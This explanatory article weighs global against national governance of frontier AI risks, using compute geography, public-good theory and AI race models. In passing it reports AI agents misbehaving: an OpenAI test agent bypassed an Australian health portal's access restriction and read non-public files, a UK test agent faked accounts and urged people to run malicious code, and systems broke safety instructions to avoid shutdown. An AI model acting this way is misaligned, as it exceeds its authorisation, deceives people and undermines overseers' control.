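# Global versus national approaches to governing the risks of advanced AI

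## What do "global" and "national" governance of advanced AI mean?

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of laws, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use the most capable AI systems. Much of the debate about it concerns the level at which governments should act. Some scholars and officials argue that the rules have to be international because certain dangers cross borders and no country can handle them alone. Others distrust a single regime for the whole world and would rely on national law, competition between countries with different rules, or many overlapping authorities. Few people hold either view without exceptions. Someone may, for example, want a treaty on AI-designed pathogens but prefer to leave the use of AI in hiring to national parliaments.

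Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and plan a journey, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading mammograms. Models keep becoming more capable, so a law that defines advanced AI by a fixed level of capability will soon cover models that nobody considers advanced.

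Governance also covers more than legislation. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe includes the behaviour and norms of companies and other private bodies. For frontier AI, these came before legislation. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most of these practices were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

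The debate concerns three main kinds of risk. First, people may misuse a model to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, for example. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make such weapons. Second, humans may lose control of a system that acts on its own. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that there are not yet reliable ways to keep control over highly autonomous systems, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid a shutdown. Third, AI may make war between states more likely. Dafoe worries about crises that escalate faster than people can manage. The evidence for some of these dangers, such as cyberattacks, is already substantial,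 but for others it consists mostly of experiments and argument.

### From domestic law to an international agency

Many arrangements are possible between a national statute and a world regulator. Most proposals fit one of six, which range from the most national to the most global.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | A case from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law only | One country, for conduct on its own territory | A speed limit |
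| Domestic law with effects abroad | One country, for anyone who wants its market or technology | Safety standards that a foreign car maker must meet to sell its cars there |
| Coordinated national laws | Several countries, each passing its own version of a shared standard | The Basel standards on how much capital banks must hold |
| Agreement among a few states | The states that sign | The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences |
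| Near-universal treaty | Almost all states | The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |
| International agency with powers of its own | The agency, within limits that states have set | The International Seabed Authority, which grants mining-exploration contracts for the ocean floor beyond national waters |

The arrangements in this range differ in whose consent a rule needs and who can undo it. A parliament that copies a banking standard into national law can later repeal that law. A state that signs a treaty has obligations to the other signatories, who will want verification, a way to check that it complies. If an agency has powers of its own, a government may have to accept a decision it opposed.

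Domestic law is not purely national when it has effects abroad, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach. On 16 November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule about data centres in other countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a supplier now needs an American licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than a small cluster of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Existing providers have ninety days to obtain licences or face export restrictions. In practice, the rule binds an operator in Malaysia that rents to Chinese firms, although no other government had a vote on it.

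The European Union is hard to place on the range from national to global governance. Its members make common laws that bind them all, so to a French minister it is an international body. In debates about global governance, it counts mostly as another domestic regulator with a large market.

People often confuse the question of whether rules should be global or national with the question of whether one body or many should make them. A single United Nations agency writes most of the global standards for civil aviation. Climate policy is also global, but a UN convention, the ozone treaty, development banks and various groups of countries all shape it. Political scientists call a set of overlapping international institutions with no hierarchy among them a regime complex. National regulation varies in the same way. France has one nuclear safety authority, while several federal agencies and the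 states regulate American banks.

Keeping the questions separate matters because an argument about one often doesn't apply to the other. The fear that one bloc might capture a world regulator, or that the regulator might impose the same mistake on everyone, is an objection to having a single body, and it has much less force against ten international bodies with different members. The complaint that a distant rule-maker knows too little about local conditions is an objection to governing at the global level, however many bodies do it.

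### The basic concepts in an apartment block

The dispute borrows much of its vocabulary from economics and political science. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it, such as the sleep neighbours lose when a tenant plays the drums at midnight. If the people affected live in another country, it is a cross-border externality.

The light in an apartment building's stairwell is a public good because nobody can exclude a tenant from it and one tenant's use leaves no less for the others. Protection from a pandemic is a global public good because it has the same two properties for countries.

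Now suppose the bulb fails. A new one costs 6 euros, and each of the ten tenants values a lit stairwell at 2 euros. Together they would get 20 euros of value from a 6-euro bulb, but any tenant who buys it alone pays 6 euros for something worth 2 to him. So each waits for the others, and the stairs stay dark. This is a collective action problem: each person does what is individually best, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But if one tenant is a nurse on the night shift who values the light at 10 euros, the nurse will buy the bulb without any agreement, and the rest will use it for free.

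Dafoe sees this general kind of problem in a high-stakes race to build AI, where each party may cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. He thinks global institutions could in principle correct it, but that uncertainty, conflicting interests and above all rivalry between great powers make that difficult.

Regulatory arbitrage is moving an activity to another jurisdiction to escape stricter rules. For example, if the owners of an apartment block ban parties after ten o'clock, a tenant might hold his party in the block next door, whose windows open on the same courtyard. This obeys the rule, but the noise still keeps his neighbours awake. Regulatory competition is when jurisdictions change their rules to attract or keep activity, as landlords might change their house rules to attract or keep tenants. It can produce worse rules or better ones.

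Noise control in the block is also an example of polycentric governance, in which many partly independent authorities at several levels adjust to one another and none is in overall charge. Neighbours agree on quiet hours, the owners' association sets house rules, the city fines the worst offenders and a national building code sets standards for soundproofing. The comparison with world politics fails in one respect, because a court can settle disputes among the neighbours, the association and the city, but no court has that authority over the United States and China.

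### Where the developers and the chips are

Few countries produce frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies working alone developed 87 of the 95 models counted worldwide, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and the Chinese firm Alibaba (11). The count includes models notable for their citations or historical interest, so it covers more than frontier models. The United Nations panel reports that American and Chinese companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models.

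Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models, is even more lopsided. The research group Epoch AI tracks it using customs records and production data. In a 27 October 2026 update in *Geopolitics of AI*, the group estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The gap seems to be widening. Epoch's yearly figures, as relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, put the American share of new compute at 60 to 63% in 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

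The United Nations panel gave the United States 75% and China 15% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, the same shares that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a year earlier in a dataset of 500 machines. The 15% estimate for China counts large machines, while the newer 10% estimate follows chip shipments, so the difference does not by itself show that China's share has fallen. No third country comes close on either measure. As of May 2025, Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

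In a report of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips since August, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, also from Epoch AI, gives an estimate of about 123,000 for a larger site in Inner Mongolia, which TikTok's owner ByteDance may be using. That is around a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, emphasises that China is short of chips, not electricity, and that with the same power supply, a leading Chinese centre would deliver about 40% of the computing of an American one.

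Within the United States, a handful of companies use or own most of the hardware. At the end of 2025, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and the order of the top two is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date. According to Stanford HAI, one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

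A chip's location does not determine who uses it. ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from remote access to machines abroad, notably in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. When a Chinese laboratory trains a model on American-designed chips in Malaysia, three governments have some claim to set the rules: Malaysia over the building, China over the company and the United States over the export of the chips.

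### Few governments, and rivals

Both sides use this geography in their arguments. People who want international rules see it as a sign that an agreement need not wait for all 193 members of the United Nations. The United States and China could bind nearly every frontier developer, and with Taiwan's cooperation they could also control most of the chip supply. Having so few countries involved also eases the collective action problem. If two hundred countries each had an equal share of frontier AI, any one of them could reasonably think that its own restraint would make no difference, but the United States and China each have too large a share to think that.

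Large sites are hard to hide, too. Epoch AI worked out Horinger's capacity largely from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, and Xataka reports that the group checked the result against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. But satellite images give only a rough idea of how much computing a building can do, and they don't show what the chips inside are used for.

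People who prefer national law can cite the same figures to argue that much of the work does not require a treaty. An American statute would cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI without any other country's agreement. The United States also has so much at stake in a serious accident that some precautions may be worth taking even if no other country contributes. But an American statute cannot readily make Alibaba take the same precautions, and the more they slow American firms down, the more this will concern the US government.

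Both camps face the difficulty that the governments that matter most are adversaries. Dafoe ranks security competition between great powers among the hardest things to govern. AI's civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, and arms control has always been especially hard for such technologies. He thinks strong global institutions for powerful AI would be a "historically unparalleled challenge", but that the world may eventually need them. Brookings (2026), the Washington research institute, saw a widening divide between the United States and China in the AI summits of the summer of 2026.

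The United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model and depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. A deal between Washington and Beijing would cover almost all the developers but give the other 190 or so governments no say over risks that may fall on their citizens. A near-universal treaty would give them a say, but it would be slower to negotiate, and most of the parties would have no frontier developer of their own to regulate.

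It is also unclear how closely the concentration of danger follows the concentration of chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet it produced 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. Many developers also release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can copy, alter and run them. Stanford HAI found that publication without restrictions was the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after access through an interface that the developer controls. Two governments acting together might decide who trains the next frontier model, but they would have no practical way to recall one that people in many countries had already downloaded.

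## Which risks of advanced AI cross borders?

AI products cross borders every day without creating a need for international rules. If a French employer uses American software that unfairly rejects older applicants, the harm happens in France, and a French court can fine the employer. The case for international rules is stronger when the people or machines that cause a harm are beyond the reach of the country that suffers it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of international initiatives partly to such cross-border externalities and partly to AI development taking place in several countries at once.

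Harm from advanced AI can reach other countries in at least four ways: remote attacks, AI agents that act on foreign computers, copied model weights (a model's trained parameters), and engineered pathogens. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Remote attacks

Hackers attacked foreign computers long before they had AI, but AI has made the attacks faster and cheaper. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on automated hacking tools such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, these began as legitimate software that used several AI agents to look for weaknesses in an organisation's own defences. Attackers often combine them with open-weight models, or with commercial models they reach through illegal resellers. The security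 company Infrawatch has found such tools running on 8,105 machines. UA.News's *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the NCSC has recorded a noticeable increase in these attacks since September, and that some broke into organisations' systems and disrupted their work.

Reports of data breaches also rose in Japan in the autumn. The country's privacy regulator received 830 in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on the website Nippon.com. The total from 1 April to 16 October was 2,094, against 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

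These numbers are weaker evidence of cross-border harm than they first appear. The accounts of the two surges do not give the attackers' locations, so some of the attacks may have been domestic. In Japan, AI's role in many of the breaches is also only suspected.

There is better evidence that foreign states are involved in attacks of this general kind. The NCSC's annual report describes Chinese activity as the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to the UK, and predicts that China and Russia will routinely use AI to pursue their geopolitical goals, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The UK and EU states also blame Russia's security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. The Polish case shows how much damage a remote attack might do, but it is not evidence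 that the attackers used AI.

### Agents on foreign computers

The risks of AI can cross borders even when no foreign enemy is involved. In the clearest case, in June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its abilities. When an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics denied it some of the information, the agent got around the restriction. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

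The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox for vulnerability reports. The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*, that it had found evidence that the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but none that it reached patient records.

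Australia had no say in how OpenAI ran the test, and learned about the breach only when the company chose to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review that will consider new laws, and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Australia may be able to punish a foreign company after a breach, but it was up to OpenAI to take the precautions that would have prevented this one, such as watching the agent in real time.

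There have been many similar incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Another occurred during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government safety body, when an agent created fake accounts to make it look as if a software change had independent support. The agent also messaged real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

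Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* compares this incident with ones that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. All three happened during evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions. The British institute had deliberately given its agent internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. So the incidents are better evidence about the dangers of testing than about what happens when a customer uses an agent at work. But foreign governments have the least influence over testing, because it happens before there is a product to keep off the market.

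### Copied and published weights

A developer can cut off an attacker who rents its model, but it can't stop one who has the weights from running the model or retraining it to remove its safeguards. The NCSC has observed Russian cyber actors adapting and retraining open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Even good laws in the developer's home country on how companies serve models to customers don't control the use of a copy in Russia.

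Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online shortly after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. However, there seems to be no well-documented case of stolen frontier weights causing serious harm abroad, so the danger of theft is still mostly inferred.

Publishing a model also benefits other countries. Bengio and colleagues note that recent open models may broaden scientific access. A researcher in Nairobi who could never afford to train a frontier model can study a published one. If a government forbids publication for safety reasons, foreign researchers lose some of these benefits, which is also a cross-border externality.

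### Engineered pathogens

No known outbreak has come from a pathogen designed with the help of AI. The evidence for this danger comes mainly from tests like those that prompted new safeguards in 2025, which could not rule out the danger but did not show that it exists.

A contagious pathogen made with the help of AI is the clearest example of a risk that crosses borders. Cyberattacks spread abroad if hackers choose foreign targets or use tools that spread, but an infected traveller can carry a disease to another country without anyone intending it. The attacker might get help from a model in one country and make the pathogen in a second, while most of the deaths occur in a third.

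### What a country gains from its own precautions

Suppose a safeguard costs the country that hosts an AI developer 10 and reduces the expected harm to the world by 30, a net gain of 20. If the host would bear only 20% of the harm, its own benefit is 6, which is less than the cost, so it declines. If it would bear 50%, its benefit is 15, and it adopts the safeguard without a treaty. In general, the host acts alone if its share of the harm is greater than the cost divided by the harm avoided, which is 10/30, or one third, in this example.

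The host with a 20% share illustrates why people want international rules. Its government may be competent and serious about protecting its citizens and still leave everyone else exposed. The other countries would avoid harm worth 24, so they could easily cover the host's shortfall of 4. But each would prefer that another country paid, so they face a collective action problem of their own.

The example of the host with a 50% share supports the case for national governance, because a large state keeps more of the benefit of its own precautions and so has more reason to act unilaterally. But it still does less than the rest of the world would like. If a second safeguard cost another 10 and reduced the harm by a further 18, the large host would decline it because its share of the benefit would be only 9, although the world as a whole would be 8 better off.

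The United States has about 4% of the world's people and roughly a quarter of its economic output. If a pandemic killed people evenly across the world, the US share of the deaths would be 4%, or 1.2 of the 30 in the example. If the harm were economic and followed output, its share would be 7.5. Both figures are below 10, so the United States would decline to spend the 10 in either case.

But the host has reason to adopt a safeguard on its own if the harm is large compared with the cost. If the same safeguard prevented harm worth 3,000, the host's 4% share would be 120, twelve times what the safeguard costs. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill much of humanity should therefore expect a well-informed American government to take many precautions without a treaty. The under-provision argument applies best to medium-sized harms and to precautions that heavily burden the host, for example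 because they may let a rival get ahead.

The calculation also assumes that the host's safeguard reduces the harm no matter what other countries do. Sometimes the reduction depends on what other countries do, and then one country's willingness to pay is not enough to achieve it.

### How many countries have to take part

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the smallest contribution or the largest one. The three cases are now called total effort, weakest link and best shot.

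Suppose three countries put efforts of 9, 8 and 2 into preventing some harm. Protection is 19 if it depends on total effort, 2 if it depends on the weakest link, and 9 if it depends on the best shot. If the first country raises its effort from 9 to 12, protection rises to 22 in the total-effort case and to 12 in the best-shot case, but stays at 2 in the weakest-link case.

The economist Hal Varian applied these types to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his model, a party's payoff is P(F)v − cx, where F is the combined effort, P(F) the probability that the system holds, v the value to the party of the system holding, x the party's own effort and c the cost of each unit of effort. When total effort matters, a party adds effort until the last unit brings it a benefit of c. It stops too early because it counts only its own v, just as the 20% host does when it declines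 the safeguard. In the simplest version with two parties, the one with the higher ratio of v to c makes all the effort and the other free rides.

In the weakest-link case, no party gains by doing more than the party that does least, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone. Free riding is less of a problem here, because a party that does less loses protection itself. If the parties are identical and trust each other to do their part, Varian finds that they choose the ideal level voluntarily. But real countries differ, and the more of them there are, the more likely one is to have high costs or little interest. Helping that country may then work better than threatening it.

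One capable party is enough to provide a best-shot good. But each party may wait for another to do the work, and Hirshleifer found that this makes under-provision worse than it is for goods that depend on everyone's combined effort.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the three types to relations between states and also discussed mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do". Mutual restraint resembles the weakest-link case because one state can spoil the result, but the incentives differ. A country that lets polio survive suffers from polio too, whereas a country that secretly builds a forbidden weapon may gain an advantage over those that comply. Mutual restraint therefore needs more verification.

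The non-AI examples in the first three rows below come from Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's book. The AI examples are rough, because many risks belong to more than one type.

| Type | What determines the result | Outside AI | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Halting the loss of the ozone layer | Reducing the number of poorly protected computers that attackers can exploit |
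| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating polio | Keeping the weights of a dangerous model from thieves |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Diverting an asteroid | Inventing a better safety test, or finding a flaw in software that everyone uses |
| Mutual restraint | Whether every capable state refrains | Ending nuclear weapons tests | Not building a system that nobody can reliably control |

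A universal treaty is unnecessary for best-shot goods, which one successful effort can provide for everyone. In November 2026, for example, people using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. One discovery was enough to alert everyone, but each operator still had to install the update, so protecting the whole web depended on many separate efforts.

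Keeping a dangerous model's weights from spreading depends on every country that has such a model, and hardly at all on other countries. If the United States guards its models perfectly but a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous one, everyone has access to it. This weakest-link problem involves few countries at present, which makes an agreement easier, but the number will grow as more countries become able to train such models or obtain copies.

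Preventing loss of control probably requires the most cooperation from each country involved. Every state that could build an uncontrollable system would have to refrain, and any of them may hope to gain by going ahead. There may be only a few such states, but if even one went ahead, the others' restraint could fail to prevent the harm.

### Which policies gain from international treatment

Governments act on policies, not on types of public good. They need to know whether, say, safety testing would benefit from cooperation more than privacy law would. Dennis, Clare and colleagues took up this question in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024). They compared nine areas of policy on data, computing and models, and judged each by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

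- cross-border externalities
- regulatory arbitrage
- uneven governance capacity, when some countries lack the expertise or money to govern AI well
- interoperability, the need for national rules and technical standards to work together.

Five areas showed strong benefits from internationalisation: oversight of companies that provide computing power, content provenance (ways to establish where a text or image came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the provenance of training data, chip distribution and bias mitigation. In its summary of the work, the Centre for Future Generations concludes that these four areas should stay at the national level or have less international involvement.

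Recent events fit much of this list. An international procedure for reporting incidents might have alerted the Australian government to the breach of its portal well before September. Oversight of computing providers matters because, for example, a Chinese laboratory can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia. However, none of the nine areas specifically covers the conduct of autonomous agents, which have since caused some of the clearest cross-border incidents.

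The low rating for bias also fits the argument in Anomaly's review that Barrett stretches the idea of a global public good too far when he applies it to human rights and cloning. Anomaly thinks the idea works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Nearly every government wants to avoid a pandemic, but governments disagree about what counts as fair treatment of women or religious minorities. They would have to settle that disagreement before they could agree on a common rule on bias.

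The rating of chip distribution is more surprising, given how few companies and countries control the supply. One possible explanation is that this concentration lets those countries act without the others. They may not be able to do so effectively, though, since smugglers have brought many chips into China.

All four factors are reasons to cooperate, so a high rating means that cooperation would be useful, not that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list the same four factors as benefits of coordination, but this is not independent confirmation, because Stephen Clare was a lead writer of their report and also co-wrote the earlier study. Their report also lists four drawbacks. International coordination constrains national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules, can require long negotiations between countries with different priorities, and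 leaves governments less room to adapt rules to their own economies and cultures.

They do not weigh the benefits of coordination against its drawbacks, and they treat whether and where to coordinate as an ongoing challenge. But the drawbacks clearly vary between policies. A shared format for incident reports would limit a parliament's freedom only a little, while an agreement on which models a country may train would limit it a great deal. A mistake in such an agreement would also affect every member.

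### Can countries defend themselves at home?

A country can sometimes protect itself from harm that originates abroad without stopping it at the source. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, which includes strengthening defences where attacks would land. They doubt that anyone can keep capable models out of the wrong hands for long, and they worry that restricting AI to a few companies would create single points of failure. They also think the model is often the wrong place for a safeguard. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links.

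The attacks of autumn 2026 largely support this argument. The tools that worried the NCSC relied on default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the interfaces between programs, rather than on new vulnerabilities or known ones that victims had failed to patch. UA.News reports that the agency considers basic security practices even more important now, because AI makes weak points easier to find and quicker to exploit. The NCSC's advice includes taking services off the public internet where possible, limiting how many requests an account can make and planting decoys that reveal an intruder.

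The NCSC's annual figures support the same conclusion. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services. A British hospital can improve its protection against all four without another government's permission. The same measures work whether the attacker is in Britain or abroad, and whether or not he uses AI.

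Defences at home can even remove the economic case for a safeguard abroad. In the earlier example where the host bears 20% of the harm, the host would lose 6 and other countries 24. If the other countries' defences stopped nine tenths of their harm, they would lose only 2.4, and the total would fall to 8.4. The safeguard costs 10, so it would no longer be worth adopting, even for the world as a whole. However, this calculation leaves out the cost of the defences, which the potential victims have to pay.

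Simple precautions may also become less effective as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while its GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre says the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But the centre also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

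Automating cyber defence will help, but Dave Chismon of the NCSC fears that defenders may struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attackers, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An attacker usually doesn't care if an agent breaks something on the victim's network, whereas a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its systems has to be sure that the agent won't shut down the wrong one.

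Resilience also has weak links, because a large company that protects its own computers well may still lose data through a small supplier or a branch in another country. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* describes a survey by the Japanese firm MM Research Institute, which found 195 information leaks at firms with 300 or fewer employees from January to September 2026, nearly double the number a year earlier. Among companies of all sizes, 36% of incidents involved outside parties such as contractors and cloud providers. The survey also found many attacks on servers at overseas offices and group companies.

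Effective national defence can also depend on foreign governments. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had finished their own tests. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says his government has since worked with the White House to keep its access to models before release. Britain has its own institute for testing frontier models, but it still needs the American government's cooperation to know which threats to defend against.

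The argument for resilience is weakest where damage spreads quickly and is hard to reverse. A company can restore its files from a backup, but a country cannot undo the deaths an engineered disease causes before a vaccine is ready, even if it has prepared with better surveillance and stocks of protective equipment. If developers lose control of a highly capable system, a foreign government may have few ways to protect its citizens, however well it has secured its own networks.

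## Does rivalry between countries lead each to take less care?

A country that cannot protect its citizens from an AI accident abroad depends on the countries that build frontier AI to prevent one. A common argument for international rules is that rivalry between these countries makes each less careful than it would otherwise be. A government that would otherwise spend six months testing a model may skip the tests if it expects its rival not to wait, and it cannot change the rival's behavior through its own national laws.

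### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. The first number in each cell of the table is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose countries A and B each choose between taking care and racing. If B is careful, A gets 3 from care and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from care and 1 from racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective action problem. Promises don't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise. The countries need a way to detect a lone racer and a penalty larger than the 1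 it gains by racing.

Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a system built in a hurry could escape its maker's control. A prize of 4 with an even chance of a disaster that leaves nothing is worth 2 on average. If B is careful, A now gets 3 from care and 2 from racing, so it has no reason to cheat, and mutual care is stable without any penalty. But mutual racing is stable too, because a careful country that faces a racer still gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side wants to be careful as long as it is confident that the other will be.

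Suppose care is worth 3 to country A if country B is also careful and 0 if B races, while racing is worth 2 if B is careful and 1 if B races. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, the expected value of care is 3p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so care is better if p is more than one half. If racing while B is careful were worth 2.8, p would have to be more than five sixths. Inspections can therefore help even when neither country wants to cheat, because they give each a reason to trust the other.

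The game two governments are playing depends partly on what they believe. A president who thinks there is little danger of losing control of AI will value racing alone at 4, while one who takes the danger seriously may value it at 2. If only one of them values it at 4, that one will race, and the other will race in response. Scientific evidence about the danger could then partly replace a treaty, provided that both governments accept it.

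### How much safety a race removes

Real developers can choose from many levels of care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

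A working AI is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. If it reduces its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds ε to its risk, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, they choose complete safety.

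If μ is 2, the gap between the best and worst possible team counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution. With five teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 20%. With only two teams, the risk is zero even at an enmity of 1.

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk in the two-team race at zero when the teams know nothing, 33% when each knows its own capability, and 42% when each also knows its rival's. A leading team that sees a rival just behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions. If this is right, an inspection system that told Washington and Beijing exactly how close they were might do harm.

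This result assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less as a number m, called decisiveness, rises. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. Cutting corners therefore brings little advantage when m is 1 but a large one when m is 10.

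They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Knowing a rival's capability increases the risk only if decisiveness is high (above 6 in the case they plot). In less decisive races, openness reduces the risk because a state that knows it is far behind tends to stop competing. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, because it was chosen as an illustration.

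Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. These are more dangerous, because each side bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. AI seems closer to this kind of race than to one in which only the winner can do damage, since the agents that broke into outside computers in 2026 did so during tests, before anyone had won.

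### Is a close race more dangerous?

In the models above, each side makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rivals that repeatedly decide whether to deploy the technology they have or wait until they understand it better. A rival that deploys can use its most powerful version or a weaker one that it knows how to handle. At the highest of three levels of knowledge, the technology is completely safe. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces a side's payoff by a smaller amount, e.

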